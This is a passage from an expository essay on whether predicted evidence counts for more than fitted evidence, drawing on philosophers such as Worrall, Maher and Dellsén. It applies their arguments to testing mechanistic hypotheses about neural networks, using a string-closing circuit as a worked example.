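Musgrave preferred to count a prediction as new if the best existing rival theory does not also make it. Einstein's prediction of Mercury's orbit qualifies because Newtonian mechanics does not straightforwardly imply the extra 43 arcseconds. But Fano notes that before 1915 most astronomers accepted Hugo von Seeliger's explanation, which kept Newton's laws and added unseen matter near the Sun. Seeliger could adjust the matter to fit the observations, so his theory also gave the right value. Einstein's prediction was therefore new in Musgrave's sense only if a rival adjusted in this way does not count.

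Jarrett Leplin wanted a kind of novelty that could support realism about scientific theories, so he combined a condition on how a theory is constructed with one on its rivals. The *independence condition* requires that someone could reconstruct the reasoning that leads to the theory without citing the result, even in general form. The *uniqueness condition* requires that, when the theory first predicts the result, no other theory gives a viable reason to expect it.

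Both conditions face objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Leplin wants the reconstruction to use the weakest sufficient premises. Richard Healey objects that the weakest premises may always mention the result, as one option in an "either … or" statement, in which case no result would ever count as new. Husain Sarkar and James Ladyman object to the uniqueness condition. A rival that appears a year later threatens the theory just as much as one that was there from the start, so favouring whichever came first seems arbitrary.

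Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, defines *functional novelty* by three conditions, without reference to history. The theorist must not have needed the data to build the theory or to choose its auxiliary assumptions. The data must be improbable beforehand. They must also differ in kind from the data the theorist did need, meaning that no ordinary generalisation from the old data would lead to the new. Improbability and difference in kind come in degrees, so functional novelty does too.

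The anomaly in Mercury's orbit is a problem for the second condition, because by 1915 it was an established fact and so hardly improbable. Fano answers that the match between the theory and the anomaly was improbable. Suppose a procedure draws one of a hundred possible lines across a grid, and only one of those lines passes through a marked square. If the procedure uses no information about the square, it has a 1% chance of hitting it, however long people have known where the square is. Einstein built his equations without using the size of the anomaly, and they gave almost exactly the right value. This argument keeps Popper's idea of risk but drops his requirement about timing. However, it is hard to say how many "lines" a real theorist had to choose from, and Fano admits that available evidence partly guides every calculation in physics.

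### Kinds of novelty for a network

Data is new here if it did not shape the hypothesis, even if the model was trained on it. It can be anything from another sentence to another network. The table below lists kinds of novelty roughly from weaker to stronger, with hypothetical examples based on the string-closing circuit. In that circuit, a detector neuron marks the opening quote, a classifier neuron's sign gives the quote type, and an attention head copies that sign to the end of the string.

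| What is new | Example | What the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples of the same kind | More short lines of Python with one quoted string | The model favours the matching quotation mark |
| A new kind of input | A double-quoted string that contains an apostrophe | If the detector also responds to the apostrophe, the head mixes the two signs and the model becomes less sure how to close the string |
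| A new intervention | Activating the detector at an ordinary word inside the string | The head copies partly from that word, which weakens the signal about quote type |
| An unmeasured internal quantity | The head's attention to the opening quote in long strings | Attention falls with length at a rate that a researcher can calculate |
| A newly trained model | The same design, trained again from different random weights | A detector, a classifier and a head that combines them appear again |
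| A new training regime | Training only on code with double quotes | No quote type classifier develops |

The prediction about attention works like Worrall's example of sodium light. Take a simplified head in which the product of the query and the key is s at the opening quote and zero at the n other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these products, so the weight on the opening quote is

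eˢ / (eˢ + n).

The hypothesis does not specify the value of s. Suppose a researcher measures a weight of 0.9 when there are 10 other tokens. Then eˢ must be 90. The weight of 0.9 is not a new prediction, because the researcher needed it to fix s. With s fixed, the hypothesis predicts a weight of 90/180, or 0.5, when there are 90 other tokens. Someone who thought the head finds the opening quote at whatever distance would expect the weight to stay near 0.9.

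The order in the table mainly reflects how much the new data differ in kind from the old, and Alai's other conditions can reverse it. "The nurse lost his stethoscope" is an ordinary English sentence, but researchers could use it to determine whether a neuron in a translation model tracks doctors or males. An intervention may provide little evidence if its outcome would be similar under a rival account, as with the sign reversals in the dispute over group operations. In that dispute, researchers already had every possible input, so they could not test new ones.

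The examples with newly trained models also test the broader claim that training tends to produce the same mechanism. Without that claim, a hypothesis about one network implies nothing about another. If a retrained model closed strings in a different way, that would be evidence against the broader claim, but the account of the original model could still be correct.

### Results that are seconds away

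Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose criteria for explanations include fruitfulness, give it a formula. They write E for an explanation, x_T for the data that researchers fitted it to, and x_I for later data that they could not access when they devised it. Then

accuracy = P(x_T | E) and fruitfulness = P(x_I | E).

Accuracy and fruitfulness are each the probability that an explanation gives to the data in question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken accuracy to a machine learning model's performance on its training and validation data, and fruitfulness to its performance on a test set.

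The formula for fruitfulness does not measure how risky a prediction was in Popper's sense, because that also depends on how probable the data are if the explanation is false. For example, the string-closing hypothesis gives a high probability to matching quotation marks in new code, but so does the hypothesis that the model follows the rules of Python by some other mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways of getting later data. An ordinary held-out set contains observations that researchers could plausibly have made before they devised the explanation, but happened not to. In a deliberate search for refuting data, researchers use the explanation to look for observations they would not otherwise have come across. Both count towards fruitfulness. Popper was stricter and regarded a test as genuine only if it was an attempt to refute the theory. For the string-closing circuit, a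 held-out set would be more lines of ordinary Python, while researchers searching for refuting data would look for strings on which the circuit should fail.

The requirement that later data be inaccessible fits astronomy better than it fits neural networks. Eddington had to wait for an eclipse, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can get its output on a new input in seconds. Temporal novelty is easy to achieve, because a researcher can make up a long sentence and almost certainly nobody will have observed the network's output on it. It is also hard to verify, because the researcher can easily look at the output before making the prediction, without necessarily leaving a trace.

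Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" the same evidence. They think such deception is rare, so they consider temporal novelty fairly easy to establish. In neural network research, the same thing can happen without deception. A researcher tries a few dozen prompts while forming an idea, drops the versions of it that fail, and keeps no record. Weeks later, the researcher tests the surviving version on similar prompts. Although every test prompt is new, the hypothesis has already been fitted to prompts of that kind.

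Such informal checks also blur Fano's distinction between fine-tuning a theory and testing it. Einstein made one failed calculation of Mercury's orbit before he succeeded, but a researcher who discards fifty hypotheses after quick checks has in effect used them to choose the fifty-first, even if each check on its own was only a test.

Some of the fitting leaves a record. When a program trains a sparse autoencoder or an alignment map, anyone with the training data can see exactly which examples it used. Sutter and colleagues could therefore train their maps on one set of names and test them on another. Historians have no such record for Lavoisier. The informal part of the fitting, in which a researcher decides what to look for, is much harder to document. Publishing a prediction before running the test shows when the researcher committed to it, but not what they had already tried.

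A prediction's temporal novelty is more secure when someone trains the network after the prediction is public. The network's outputs and activations did not exist when the researcher made the prediction, so the prediction's novelty does not depend on anyone remembering which inputs they had already tried. The researcher may still have studied similar networks, and the prediction may still be an easy one.

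## Does evidence count for more when it was predicted than when it was fitted?

In the 1840s, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about whether a successful prediction is a special kind of evidence. Many scientists defended hypotheses about unobservable things by arguing that they fitted the known facts. Critics objected that anyone can adjust such a hypothesis until it fits. Whewell answered that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, so it must be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Mill replied that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them so much weight.

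In 1921, John Maynard Keynes explained why predicted evidence might seem to count for more than fitted evidence even if it doesn't. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while someone who builds a hypothesis to fit the data may have none. The first hypothesis then has more support overall, but because of that other reason rather than the timing. If the hypothesis was only a guess, Keynes thought, making it before the data came in added nothing to its value. Peter Achinstein also thinks the appeal of prediction is an illusion. He attributes it to other factors, such as the procedure that produced the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*.

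Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this position easier to see. Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, H and R, is true, and that H has a probability of 0.2 to begin with. After a result E, its probability is

P(H | E) = 0.2 × P(E | H) / (0.2 × P(E | H) + 0.8 × P(E | R)).

If H and R fit the familiar data equally well, P(E | H) and P(E | R) are equal and cancel out, so the probability of H stays at 0.2 however much familiar data a researcher collects. If the researcher then tries a new kind of input and gets a result that has probability 0.95 under H and 0.05 under R, the probability of H rises to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83.

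The formula doesn't depend on when anyone learned the result. If the result had been recorded ten years earlier, it would raise the probability of H by the same amount, as long as nobody had adjusted either hypothesis to fit it. The new input matters because the two hypotheses predict different results for it.

Predictivists therefore have to say what the formula leaves out. According to *strong predictivism*, prediction is in itself better than accommodation. According to *weak predictivism*, a successful prediction is a sign of some other feature that makes a hypothesis more credible, such as simplicity or a reliable method. A weak predictivist who could check that feature directly would no longer need to know whether the evidence was predicted or accommodated.

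Strong predictivism has few defenders. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that it gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated, which no existing theory of justification treats as evidence. Syrjänen adds that it seems to make ignorance a virtue, because a scientist would do better not to know a relevant fact than to know and use it. Weak predictivism is much less controversial, and disputes about it are mostly over what prediction indicates and how reliably.

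### Support from fitted data

The most extreme view is that a hypothesis gets no support from data that its author used to build it. Ronald Giere defended this in 1984 because such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. The experiment could have come out differently, but whether a given outcome contradicts a given hypothesis doesn't depend on what the author had in mind.

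Howson also gave a simple counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, repeating this 1,000 times. If 300 draws are black, the obvious hypothesis is that 30% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. This hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, yet they support it very well. This support depends on the unquestioned background assumption that each draw is random and has the same chance of being black.

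Dellsén points out another odd consequence of Giere's view. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more result while still fitting all the others. The scientist has now designed the modified hypothesis to fit all these results, so on Giere's view none of them supports it. The original would still have strong support, although it fits the facts less well.

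Deborah Mayo traced the mistake to an ambiguity in the phrase "no matter what". A hypothesis built from the data will fit them no matter what the data are, but it does not follow that it will fit them no matter whether it is true. Mayo's example is a teacher who calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher would have found an average to match whatever the scores had been, but a false average would not fit the scores. The fit is therefore excellent evidence for the stated average, even though the teacher used every score to calculate it.

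Mayo's own criterion is *severity*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the evidence and would probably have failed to fit if it were false. Surprising predictions often provide severe tests, which would explain why they are persuasive, but the class average shows that fitted data can too. Mayo also cites the 1919 eclipse expeditions. One set of photographs seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers discarded it after concluding that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They formed this hypothesis in response to the photographs, but Mayo thinks the evidence tested it severely. Robert Hudson disagrees and argues that there were legitimate reasons to think the photographs might have been reliable.

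Other uses of fitted data fail the criterion. Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. So many comparisons were likely to produce some strong correlations by chance, as in the brain scan of the dead salmon. A researcher who picked one of these correlations and proposed a hypothesis to match would not have tested the hypothesis severely, because the search would probably have turned up a strong correlation even if no real connection existed.

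Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo applies two definitions of severity here. In the class average example, she asks whether one particular hypothesis would fit if it were false. In the infant care example, she asks whether the whole search would produce a hypothesis that fits even if there were nothing to find. Mayo accepts that there are two versions but argues that they express a single idea. Either way, a reader has to know about the search to judge how severe the test was. Someone who saw only the correlation between weaning and nail-biting could not tell whether the researcher had examined one pair of variables or hundreds.

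### Adjustable parameters

John Worrall's account explains why fitted data are good evidence in the urn example but often poor evidence elsewhere. When a scientist uses data to set one of a theory's free parameters, such as the wavelength of sodium light, Worrall says the data support that version of the theory only if something else supports the theory's core claim. In the urn example, the core claim is that the draws are random, which everyone accepts. When the core claim is disputed, the fit does nothing to settle the disagreement.

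Howson has a related argument, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose two theories, A and B, each have a probability of 0.5. Theory A implies a certain result. Theory B has a parameter with four equally probable values, and only one of them implies the result. That version of B therefore has a probability of 0.125. When the result comes in, it rules out the other three versions, and Bayes' theorem gives

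P(A | result) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

The data raise the probability of B's surviving version from 0.125 to 0.2, so they support it against the other versions. But they lower the probability of B as a whole from 0.5 to 0.2. Theory A gains because it has nothing to adjust. Howson takes examples like this to show that the difference comes from the prior probabilities, and that prediction as such has no special force.

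Worrall's favourite case from the history of astronomy has the same structure. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's system this follows from the core idea, because the Earth is a moving planet that overtakes some planets and is overtaken by others. In Ptolemy's system, astronomers had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to produce the effect. The backward motion had been known for centuries, but Worrall counts it as strong support for Copernicus and only conditional support for Ptolemy.

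Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, argues that Worrall gives two separate accounts. The first depends on whether the theory has a free parameter that the evidence could set, so the date of the evidence is irrelevant, as Worrall says. The second depends on whether the scientist actually used the evidence to build the theory. Schindler concludes that the second account, contrary to Worrall's intentions, gives a good reason to prefer evidence found after the theory was built, since the scientist could not have used it.

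Hitchcock and Sober explain the danger of free parameters by *overfitting*. Real data contain random errors, so a curve that passes exactly through every data point has followed the errors as well as the underlying pattern. It will tend to predict new points badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict, using only the data it has already fitted:

score = log P(data | L(M)) − k.

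Here M is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each additional parameter lowers the score by one point, so it is worth including only if it makes the data at least e, or about 2.7, times as probable. Suppose the best straight line, with two parameters, gives the data a log probability of −20, and a much more flexible curve with ten parameters gives −14. The line scores −22 and the flexible curve −24, so the line should predict better even though it fits less well.

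Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor proposes a theory from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes hers. If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, we learn nothing further from Penny's prediction. If we don't know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on which of these situations is more common in science.

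Even they do not think accommodation is always risky. In another of their examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She does not need to predict the width first. Douglas and Magnus observe that examples like this concern inferring a pattern, or a quantity such as the desk's width, from measurements. Explaining why a pattern exists is a further step, and the argument from overfitting is much less clear there, because often nobody can say how many adjustable parameters the explanatory theory has.

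Peter Lipton's *fudging* argument applies to these less formal cases. A scientist who already knows the right answer has a motive to force the theory to produce it, even if that makes the theory worse. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. After learning that certain substances gain weight as they burn, some chemists proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the observation but made little sense given their other beliefs about matter. A scientist who makes a prediction cannot fudge the theory in this way, because they do not yet know the right answer.

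Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory has been fudged, especially when the theory is their own. An awkward adjustment may look natural to the person who made it. Knowing that a theory was fitted to its data is therefore a reason to suspect fudging that nobody has noticed. Other scientists can sometimes detect fudging by inspecting the theory itself. No chemist needed to know the history of the phlogiston theory to find negative weight suspicious. Lipton's argument is therefore strongest for theories that are hard to inspect, and it does not apply where the adjustment is obvious to everyone.

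Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers, asking whether new phenomena that a theory correctly predicts are better evidence for it than known phenomena that it explains.

| Which is better evidence? | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

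The question was about temporal novelty and did not specify whether anyone had used the known phenomena to build the theory. Some respondents may have preferred new phenomena because they suspected fudging, which is the reason a weak predictivist would give. The answers show only that the profession is divided.

### Evidence about the forecaster

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines two people predicting the 100th toss of a coin. One watches the first 99 tosses, which look random, then reads back the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. The other lists 100 results before any toss takes place. The first 99 tosses match this list exactly, and its last entry is heads. Most people Maher asked gave the first person's prediction a probability of about one half and the second person's a probability close to one, although both people had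 endorsed the same sequence and the same 99 tosses agreed with it.

Maher's explanation is that the 99 correct predictions are evidence that the second person has a reliable method for predicting the coin, even if nobody can imagine what it is. Reading back known results is no evidence of any method. Maher first works this out for the simplest case, where a method is either completely reliable or no better than guessing.

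A shorter run of predictions is enough to show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster makes ten calls, each with two possible outcomes, and the probability that the method is reliable is 0.01 at the start. A reliable method gets all ten right. Someone who guesses does so with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. After ten correct calls, the probability that the method is reliable is

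0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91.

If the forecaster saw the ten results first, a reliable method and a useless one would both match them, so the probability that the method is reliable stays at 0.01. The eleventh call then has a 0.505 probability of being right, compared with about 0.96 if the forecaster had predicted the first ten.

Maher's general result is that, under certain assumptions,

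P(H | E, not O) > P(H | E, O),

where H is the hypothesis that the method produced, E is the evidence, and O means that the method had access to E. One assumption is that we are not already certain how reliable the method is. If we know that someone is guessing, ten correct calls are just luck. Another is that giving the method access to the evidence is not itself a clue to the truth. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin 100 times in advance and shows people the first 99 results only when the last toss was heads. In that case, accommodation would be the better sign that the next toss is heads.

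Maher thinks that chemists reasoned as his explanation implies. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements that would fill gaps in his table of the 62 known elements. Chemists were sceptical until others discovered gallium and then scandium, which matched two of the descriptions. Their confidence in the third prediction then rose sharply, although the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third element, germanium, was discovered. Maher thinks the only plausible explanation is that the successes made chemists trust Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns among the elements.

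Historians and philosophers have argued about this case ever since. Eric Scerri and Worrall deny that the timing of the discoveries mattered much to the table's acceptance. Worrall argues similarly about Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a disc's shadow. The spot did appear, but Worrall argues that scientists at the time cared more about the theory's account of the long-known patterns at a straight edge. Douglas and Magnus think such cases are unlikely to settle the question, because a theory that makes a famous prediction often also gives an elegant account of old facts.

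Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin story. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people say the alternation will continue. The one who watched the tosses now seems about as credible as the one who predicted them. Lange concludes that the original contrast was not really between prediction and accommodation. A random-looking list of 99 results is an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of claims where the truth of some gives no support to the others. "The sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number" is another example. If someone predicts the whole list correctly, we infer that something must connect the results after all. With an alternating sequence, the connection is obvious without a prediction.

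In Lange's view, accommodation is suspect in science because it tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions. For example, to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, Hendrik Lorentz added to his theory of electromagnetism the claim that moving objects contract. Evidence for either the theory or the added claim did not support the other. Worrall rejects both Maher's and Lange's accounts in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013). He argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's view is best understood as an imperfect version of Worrall's own. He also thinks his account explains the coin examples better than Lange's does.

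Schindler raises a more basic doubt about such examples. Nobody expects to be able to predict a fair coin, so the success of the person with the list is more surprising than a successful scientific prediction usually is. If forecasters without any special method were right 90% of the time instead of half the time, they would make ten correct calls with probability 0.35. Ten correct calls would then raise the probability of a reliable method from 0.01 to only about 0.03.

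Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. Hitting a target is evidence of good aim if the target was already set up, but not if someone painted it around the arrow afterwards. White wants to explain why the theorist chose a theory that implies the result, not why the theory implies it, which is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on the theorist. One possible explanation is that the theorist designed the theory to imply the result. If we can rule that out, the choice is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones.

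White considers this a form of strong predictivism. He argues that even someone with all the available evidence cannot be sure how reliable our instruments, senses and standards of reasoning are, and that successful predictions give continuing evidence that they are working. Dellsén classes White as a weak predictivist, which seems right, since prediction matters in White's account as a sign of reliability. But White's point about uncertainty is a good reply to critics who say that a fully informed scientist could ignore predictions, and as Douglas and Magnus say, no actual scientist is fully informed.

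Eric Barnes applies the same idea to a community where people rely on one another's judgement. Suppose Eva wants to evaluate a theory and consults two scientists she trusts. Peter endorses the theory without having observed one of its consequences, while Alex endorses it partly because he has observed that consequence. Peter must have other background beliefs that support the theory, even if Eva doesn't know what they are. When the consequence turns out to be true, Eva becomes more confident in those beliefs, and therefore in the theory. It doesn't test Alex's background beliefs in the same way, because he relied partly on the consequence itself.

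People who predict usually have independent reasons. Keynes used this fact to explain away the apparent advantage of prediction, and Barnes's argument starts from it too. Keynes was considering someone who already knows those reasons and has weighed them. Eva doesn't know Peter's reasons, so she learns something new from his success. If Peter published them and she could evaluate them herself, most of prediction's advantage would presumably disappear.

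Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, tested whether ordinary people reason this way by asking 101 of them about a patient who sees two doctors. One doctor diagnoses a disease and correctly predicts which three of twenty routine tests will be positive. The other sees the same results first and then diagnoses a different disease. On average, participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and many explained that this doctor must have more knowledge or experience. But more than half gave explanations that favoured neither doctor, often because both had the same evidence. A few trusted the predicting doctor less because they thought someone who already has a theory looks for confirmation.

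### When fitted data are better evidence

Dellsén builds an argument on that last suspicion. Scientists sometimes report data that are wrong, though philosophers usually treat data as certain. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it, and so may invent data, leave out inconvenient measurements or see things that are not there. Someone who gathers data before having any hypothesis can choose one that fits, and so has no need to distort the data. Dellsén concludes that, all else being equal, we should have more confidence in accommodated data than in predicted data.

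Some of Dellsén's examples are deliberate frauds, but the distortion can also be innocent. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he thought made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, which does not exist. Many were probably sincere and saw what they expected to see. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments are a more doubtful case. His theory implied a ratio of three to one between yellow and green peas, and he reported 3.01 to one. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought that Mendel's results as a whole were too good to be true and suspected an assistant of adjusting them.

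To show how doubts about data affect a hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.2 if they are not. If we are 99% confident in the data, its probability is 0.794. If we are only 90% confident, because the scientist had predicted the result and wanted to see it, its probability is 0.74.

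The advantage disappears if we know that the data are sound, for instance because we collected them ourselves. It is also small when others can easily check the data and would soon discover fraud. Dellsén's contrast is clearest when all the data existed before anyone had the hypothesis in mind. It is less clear when researchers alternate between gathering data and revising their hypotheses, because someone with a half-built hypothesis already has a reason to protect it and can drop an awkward observation as an outlier.

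Dellsén does not deny that prediction has advantages of its own, such as those Maher and Lange describe. In most cases, some considerations will favor predicted evidence and others fitted evidence, with no obvious way to weigh them. He suggests this may be why scientists in many historical episodes showed no clear preference for predictions.

Syrjänen goes further and concludes that there is no general or important reason to prefer novel predictions. Syrjänen accepts that overfitting, fudging and searching through many hypotheses are problems, but argues that prediction has problems too, and that once we take these into account, the difference either disappears or follows from more basic principles. Any advantage prediction has is modest, and more accommodated data can often outweigh it. Syrjänen instead proposes judging a theory by what it entails, considering how specific its consequences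 are and how wide a range of facts they cover.

This is good advice when scientists can tell exactly what a theory implies. It is harder to follow when the theory is a loose description that its author can interpret in several ways, because its implications may depend on what the author already knows. Douglas and Magnus favour a pluralist view, on which prediction can be a sign of different good things in different situations. On this view, we need to ask which of the problems with accommodation occur in each field.

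### Hypotheses about neural networks

Hypotheses about neural networks are often very flexible. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found about 45,500 consistent interpretations of one tiny network. Suppose the core claim is that some attention head in a model copies the type of quotation mark, and a researcher searches for the head that fits best. On Worrall's account, the search supports choosing that head over others only if there is independent reason to think that any head copies the type of quotation mark.

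Akaike's formula is harder to apply to hypotheses about neural networks. A researcher who chooses between the labels "doctor" and "male" for a neuron is adjusting the hypothesis, but there is no obvious value for k, the number of adjustable parameters. There is usually no measurement error either, since a network with fixed weights can be run so that it gives the same output every time. A hypothesis can instead overfit the accidental features of a set of prompts. Nobody can calculate a penalty for this, so researchers are like someone who hears about Penny and Annie without seeing their theories. Success on prompts that played no part in the search is therefore informative.

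Unreported searches make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher tries fifty hypotheses, all of them worthless, and checks each on five prompts with two possible outcomes. Each hypothesis has a 1 in 32 chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. A reader who sees only the survivor and its five correct results will greatly overestimate the evidence for it. If the researcher then tests the survivor on five fresh prompts, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing again. Publishing all fifty attempts would also help, because readers could then allow for the search.

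Testing a hypothesis on fresh prompts of the same kind doesn't rule out rivals that make the same predictions. Both of the main calculations above, and any judgement of severity, require an estimate of how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were false. Interpretability researchers seldom state a rival from which to get that estimate. The string-closing circuit should be compared with other mechanisms that follow the rules of Python, rather than with a coin toss. Because those mechanisms would make largely the same predictions on ordinary code, even a thousand correct results there would hardly favour the circuit.

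Maher's argument applies unusually well to neural networks, because a researcher can use one method on many of them. Li and colleagues, for example, used attention patterns to make predictions about 270 small transformers. A researcher can tell from a record of that size how often a method leads to correct predictions, and so how far to trust its next hypothesis about a similar network. Keynes's independent reasons are likely to be weaker than in physics or chemistry, because there is much less established theory about which mechanisms training produces.

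Dellsén's concern about distorted data applies more to some results than to others. If a network's weights are public, anyone can repeat a test of its outputs in minutes, so there is little to gain from making up the result. But some results depend on human judgement, as when researchers read passages that activate a feature and decide whether they match its proposed label. A researcher who has already announced the label may see a match because they expect one, like Blondlot's colleagues looking for brighter sparks. One remedy is to mix these passages with others that don't activate the feature, then give them all to someone who doesn't know which label to expect.

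## How is a mechanistic hypothesis tested on new kinds of input?

A careful test on new inputs has about seven steps, most of which come before the network processes anything. The example here is the string-closing circuit, with invented numbers. In the simplified version of its attention head, attention to the opening quotation mark falls from 0.9 when there are 10 other tokens to 0.5 when there are 90.

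1. State the hypothesis precisely enough to yield outputs. "A head copies the quote type" doesn't imply anything definite about long strings. Suppose the researcher adds that the model's preference for the right closing mark, measured as a gap in logits, is proportional to the head's attention to the opening mark. If the gap is 4 with 10 other tokens, it should be 4 × 0.5/0.9, or about 2.2, with 90.
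2. Name the rivals. The head might find the opening mark equally well at any distance, in which case the gap would stay at 4.
3. Find discriminating inputs, which here are long strings.
4. Fix a threshold. An average gap between 1.9 and 2.5 might count as success and anything else as failure.
5. Record the predictions, the threshold and the method of generating inputs.
6. Run the test and report every result.
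7. Compare the prediction with a baseline that ignores the internals. Someone who had measured only outputs might know that the gap is 4 with 10 tokens and 3.1 with 40. A straight line through those points gives 1.6 with 90.

If the measured gap is 2.2, the hypothesis has predicted it better than both the rival and the baseline. If it is 1.6, the hypothesis has failed. The gap shrank as expected, but the outputs alone were enough to predict that much shrinkage.

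### Rivals, thresholds and records

A computer can help find tests for which rival hypotheses predict different results. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a program that starts with candidate accounts that all fit a network's past behaviour. It repeatedly runs the least demanding intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, then discards those that predicted wrongly. In one setting, with small image-processing networks, it never needed more than six interventions. Six interventions can reduce 64 candidates to one if each eliminates half of those remaining.

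When the list of candidates included the right hypothesis, the program's conclusions matched the network on every intervention they covered, in all 53,496 runs. When no candidate matched the network, the program could still finish with the surviving candidates in agreement, but its conclusion was worthless. A surviving hypothesis therefore has to predict well in absolute terms, not just better than its named rivals, which is one reason to set a threshold.

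Some rival hypotheses predict the same output for every input, as in the dispute over group operations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* mentions Quicksort and Mergesort, two ways of sorting a list that always return the same result. Researchers can distinguish such hypotheses only by measuring or intervening on the network's internals.

A threshold is useful only if a wrong hypothesis could miss it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a small transformer that tracks brackets. Before the analysis, McCann set four thresholds for how closely a specification of the model should match its outputs, its weights, and the effects of patching and ablating its components. McCann acknowledges that three of these tests could not fail on the original model. The specification was a rewritten version of the model, so the weights matched by construction, and the method of predicting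 a component's effect was mathematically equivalent to measuring it. The specification failed the remaining test, on outputs, with a discrepancy 1.74 times the limit. When McCann used one trained model to predict effects in another, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99.

Along with the prediction, researchers should record the distributions of inputs and interventions that a score refers to. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends declaring both because the score can change with the choice of interventions. It also uses statistics that remain valid when researchers check results as they come in. With ordinary statistics, researchers who keep adding inputs until the result looks good will get too many false positives.

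### Making new kinds of input

Biderman and colleagues want test inputs on which the hypothesised mechanism would still work but competing shortcuts would fail. Researchers can make such inputs in several ways.

Researchers who train the network themselves can use *training data that leave the rule ambiguous*. Li and colleagues did this with brackets and with English questions. They trained 79 transformers to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. In the training sentences, both rules always pick the same word. In "The unicorn that does wait can move the dogs", the first rule moves "does" and the second moves "can". All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two groups on sentences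 where the rules differ. This method is hard to apply to a commercial language model, because its training text is too varied for anyone to exclude every sentence that distinguishes the rules.

*Longer inputs* are easier to produce. A mechanism that depends on absolute positions can work at every length in the training data and fail just beyond it. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was no better than chance by length 50. A network with a different kind of memory, also trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols, still worked at length 500 in 27 of the 30 runs where it learned its training task.

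*Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* derives a condition on the weights of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Networks that meet the condition are supposed to give correct answers at any length. Networks from ten training runs that met it were always right on sequences of a million symbols, more than 66,000 times the training length. However, networks that were too small could meet the condition and still give wrong answers, and hardly any networks of two more complicated recurrent designs met it.

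*Recombined inputs* put familiar parts together in unfamiliar ways. One of McCann's test sets has deep nests of a single type of bracket surrounded by shallow mixtures of several types. A test set's label can be misleading, so the set needs to be compared with the training data. Another of McCann's sets consists of "long" sequences of 50 to 60 tokens, but the model had trained on lengths of up to 62, so their length was not new.

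*Changed formats* keep the task the same but change how it is presented, such as by translating the prompt, adding typing errors or inserting irrelevant text. The hypothesis should imply which of these changes matter.

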